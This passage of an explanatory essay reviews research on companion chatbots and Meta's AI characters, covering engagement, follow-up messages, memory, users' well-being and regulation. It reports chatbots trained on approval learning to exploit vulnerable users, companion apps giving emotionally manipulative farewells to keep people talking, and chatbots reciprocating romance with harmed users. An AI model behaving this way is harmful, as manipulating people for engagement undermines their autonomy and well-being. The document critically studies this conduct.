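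No real users took part, and it is hard to know how closely a language model playing a gullible person resembles one. Williams and colleagues also trained directly on the simulated users' approval, while Meta relies mostly on annotators. Williams and colleagues consider annotators harder to exploit because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person judging it, though they make an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's do. But an annotator paid to play a user probably reveals less than someone confiding in a character. The chatbot is more likely to learn to exploit people through the thumbs-up predictor, which learns from real users.

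Later work suggests the danger is less inevitable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four situations and trained 11 models with GRPO, the method Meta settled on. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less. But two medium-sized models that had no safety training exploited them heavily, so the protection seems to come from safety training rather than size. GRPO can only strengthen replies that a model already tends to write, and a safety-trained model seldom writes the worst ones. In the advice settings, models could also earn a high score in harmless ways, such as asking the user a question.

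Larger models exploited users more when the chatbot was a general assistant giving advice or was answering political questions. This pattern no longer held when the general assistant was told it was a therapist. That matters for AI Studio, where creators write their characters' roles. A stress-ball character might show more of a therapist's caution than a flirtatious one. However, the results may not carry over to the models Meta deployed, which had 70 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for the largest model in the study.

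Competition for attention may add to the pressure. In the social media simulation in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training that raised engagement by 7.5% also produced 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even when the models were told to stay truthful. Those models wrote for an audience rather than keeping one person company, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a Meta character would mislead someone.

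Meta's safety checks include automatic classifiers that screen characters when people create or change them, and block unsafe prompts and replies during chats. Human reviewers handle unclear cases. Before deployment, a new model must also pass automated tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. These checks have a good chance of stopping a character that tells someone to take drugs. They are less suited to catching a character that agrees a little too readily every day, because no single message would look unsafe.

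The paper reports that the model's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 19.6% in the first version to 14.6% in the last on Meta's internal tests, and that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3% to 63% by V8. Most users probably liked both changes, but a model that was learning to humour people would also refuse less and sound more cheerful. The paper gives no figure for how often unsafe replies got through. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as being for "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but none of their reported results measures users' well-being.

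## What studies of users show, and the case against engagement-driven companions

### When a chatbot writes first

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, an experimental companion chatbot that the two researchers built and ran with nine office colleagues in Japan for about a month in early 2026. Lita sent 428 unprompted messages on Slack, a workplace messaging app, and users answered 22.4% of them within an hour. When Lita was responding to something a user had just written, the user wrote again within an hour 72.6% of the time. The logs also include the first author's own account.

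The comparison probably makes unprompted messages look worse than they are. Someone who has just written to Lita is at the keyboard and may be in the middle of a conversation, whereas an unprompted message can arrive during a meeting. A fairer test would pick moments at random, send a message at half of them, and compare how often people chatted in the following hour with and without a message. Ikeda and Ishikawa had no such comparison group, so their figures don't show how many conversations happened because of the messages.

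Lita could also write far more often than Meta's characters. Every three minutes, it drafted a message to each user, and a second model screened the draft. That model blocked about 99% of drafts, usually for repeating a recent theme, but it could let Lita write again after an unanswered message, which Meta's limits rule out.

Users replied least often to messages that referred to something they had said earlier. They answered 22 of 123 (18%), compared with 40 of 172 (23%) that continued a recent conversation. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that recalling personal details brings people back.

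Users liked the feature more than the reply rate suggests. Six of the nine chose Lita's habit of starting conversations as one of the best things about it, and only one chose its memory. Two complained that it kept returning to the same subjects, and one of them said this made replying "feel like a chore". After a month, six described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet.

In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) tested PITCH, a chatbot whose messages had a clearer purpose. For 14 days, it messaged 12 graduate students at times they chose, asking about their plans each morning and how the day had gone each evening. The paper analyses the 336 conversations and leaves out the students' stated opinions, so what they valued can only be inferred from what they did. Ten of them took up PITCH's suggestions. One had no time for a break between meetings, agreed to take a few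 deep breaths instead, and told PITCH that evening that the breaths had helped. Five sent progress reports that PITCH hadn't asked for, one of which, "having lunch now", gave the paper its title.

Students pushed back more often against a version of PITCH that had a specific goal for each conversation, such as mindfulness or focused work, and kept returning to it even when a student was unwell. Refusals made up 3.7% of students' turns with that version and 1.2% with a version that had the same general goal every day. Students also left PITCH's last message unanswered in about a third of all conversations. They had signed up for the check-ins and knew when to expect them, so the study is good evidence that people can welcome messages they have asked for, but much weaker evidence that they would welcome messages from a film character at a time Meta picks.

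### Pressure to stay in a conversation

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how chatbots on six companion apps, none of them Meta's, respond when a user tries to leave. A language model, GPT-4o, played the users, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

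The researchers judged 37.4% of responses from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer without them. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

The researchers then tried the same tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary goodbye in return sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The researchers describe this as an increase of up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone kept writing after an ordinary goodbye.

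The "one more thing" line kept people talking by making them curious, while more forceful lines, such as a character grabbing the user's arm, made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line and found that about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

In a later experiment, people who read the "one more thing" line were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only engagement and cancellations could easily conclude that the line was harmless.

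These participants were paid for a single session and received the messages while they were still in the chat. A follow-up reaches someone who has already left and may find it easier to ignore. The results therefore don't predict how many people would answer a follow-up, although a developer could easily put the same kind of hook in one.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* shows much more extreme attachment in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of their chats were with GPT-4o, and a language model labelled their 391,562 messages. After a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as it was after other messages at a similar point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within its next three messages.

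Romance may not have caused the longer conversations, since people who were already absorbed in a chat may have been more likely to become romantic. The study also can't show how common such cases are, because it included only people who had come to harm. It is more useful as a warning about follow-up messages. The 19 users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to just over half of them. A cheerful follow-up a few days later would be a bad way to reopen any of those conversations.

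### Habit and well-being over time

The best evidence against the fear that companion chatbots are unusually addictive is a randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished. Four weeks later, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey (62%) said they had carried on after the trial, compared with 14 of the 65 Replika users (22%).

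Wordle is a demanding comparison, because it is also very good at bringing people back every day. The trial also assigned people to Replika whether or not they wanted a companion, so it may have missed the few who would become strongly attached. The trial is still evidence against the idea that any daily contact with a companion soon becomes a habit. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their social lives either.

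Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people in the United States who had chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who at first used the chatbots more intensively, used them for companionship or confided in them tended to do the same a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being.

The links were small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive in the first survey was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower in the second. A trial with 155 people would be very unlikely to detect an effect of that size, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

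Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots take the place of time with other people. In their model, one standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

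However, the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to link. If someone's closest friend moved away that year, they might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with a character, and the analysis would give the same result. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can recover the missing answers.

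They also argue against designing companions mainly for engagement, because people can use a companion longer and more often even as it displaces human company. This argument is stronger than their evidence for displacement, because it requires only that measures like Meta's can't show whether companions are harmful on average, not that they are.

### Consent to be contacted

De Freitas and colleagues object that emotionally charged farewells raise problems of consent and autonomy, because they influence people who have just said they want to stop. Their argument extends to follow-up messages. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film recommendation on Monday hasn't agreed to hear from it again on Thursday.

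Meta's best reply is that its limits keep the intrusion small, since someone who isn't interested has only one message to ignore. This is reasonable for people who ignore the message.

Meta's limit on unanswered messages is a less convincing safeguard for people who feel they ought to reply. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, 43% of the people who kept writing were polite to the chatbot, and the share was about the same among those whose chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm. A user who answers a follow-up with "sorry, busy today" has still replied, so the limit no longer protects them. PITCH largely avoided this problem by letting people choose when it would write. Meta could similarly ask users before a character sends its first follow-up.

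### Memory that looks like care

When a character asks a user how a trip to the cinema with their father went, it seems to have been thinking about the user, but the message is meant to keep the user coming back.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, argue that memory helps give a relationship with a chatbot "a shared past", whether or not the chatbot feels anything. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. The posters described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also guilt, obligation and grief, even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse and couldn't confirm anyone's age, so the posts don't show how many teenagers feel this way. They do suggest that some people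 will feel they owe a message an answer even if it is labelled as coming from an AI.

Users also can't see how a companion's memory works. Lita's users gave it 67% of the possible score for remembering past conversations, and its store of facts about them did work. But two other stores, meant to build profiles of each user and of Lita itself, never combined new observations with old ones, because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and Japanese is normally written without spaces. Lita still chatted fluently, and Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only when they audited the system months later. A user of Meta's characters would find it just as hard to tell from a friendly question what Meta had stored, or whether a contract worker had read it.

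On the other hand, many people want a companion to remember them. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which users felt that forgotten details disrupted the relationship, and one of Lita's users complained that it forgot they had discussed a subject and raised it again. PITCH's question about deep breaths would have made no sense without the morning's conversation. Removing memory would make companions worse for many of the people who like them. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion remembers, so that it could still refer to earlier conversations but a user could rule out a question about their father.

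### Lonely people and minors

Critics often worry most about people who have few others to talk to. The evidence on lonely adults is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users in which loneliness fell overall, but people who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier. That study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and lonely people may have chatted more to begin with.

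Guingrich and Graziano tested the worry more directly by sorting their Replika users into more and less vulnerable groups, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. The 31 more vulnerable people did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. People who began the trial wanting company were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike. Those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, but mostly described those effects as helpful. The findings rely on self-reports over three weeks, so they could miss a slow change that a user wouldn't notice or would prefer not to admit.

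There is much less evidence about minors. The trial and the Character.AI surveys included only adults, and the Reddit study relied on guesses about which users were teenagers. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 8 September 2025, the US senator Edward Markey (2025) argued that this lack of research was a reason to keep minors away from Meta's chatbots until the company could show that they were safe. He accepted that chatbots might bring benefits with proper oversight. Because so little is known about how chatbots affect teenagers, the case for caution is stronger for them than for lonely adults, who can weigh the comfort against the risks themselves.

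### How lawmakers responded

Markey wrote his letter after Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, on 14 August 2025. The document allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the letter, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly reviewed and approved the document. Meta said the passage was an error and revised the standards after Reuters made them public.

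In the letter, Markey asked Meta for a copy of the standards, an account of how staff used them to develop and test chatbots, and any research on how chatbots affect young people emotionally. He had asked about such research in 2023 and got no answer, though Meta did confirm that year that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI. Markey also asked Meta to stop minors from using its chatbots altogether. Meta later paused teenagers' access to AI characters, which met part of that request, but they could still use Meta AI.

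The letter's questions are about what a chatbot may say to a child and what Meta does with the child's data. It does not mention follow-up messages, although Business Insider had reported on them two months earlier. Such standards could make a follow-up less harmful, but they would not address whether a character should send one at all.

Existing rules on manipulation come closer to addressing that question. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that undermine consumers' autonomy. They also argue that such farewells fit the European Union's AI Act, which covers manipulative techniques that override people's choices. A regulator could make that argument fairly easily about a character that tells a departing user "you're not going", but much less easily about one that asks, three days later,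 whether the user has found any new soundtracks.
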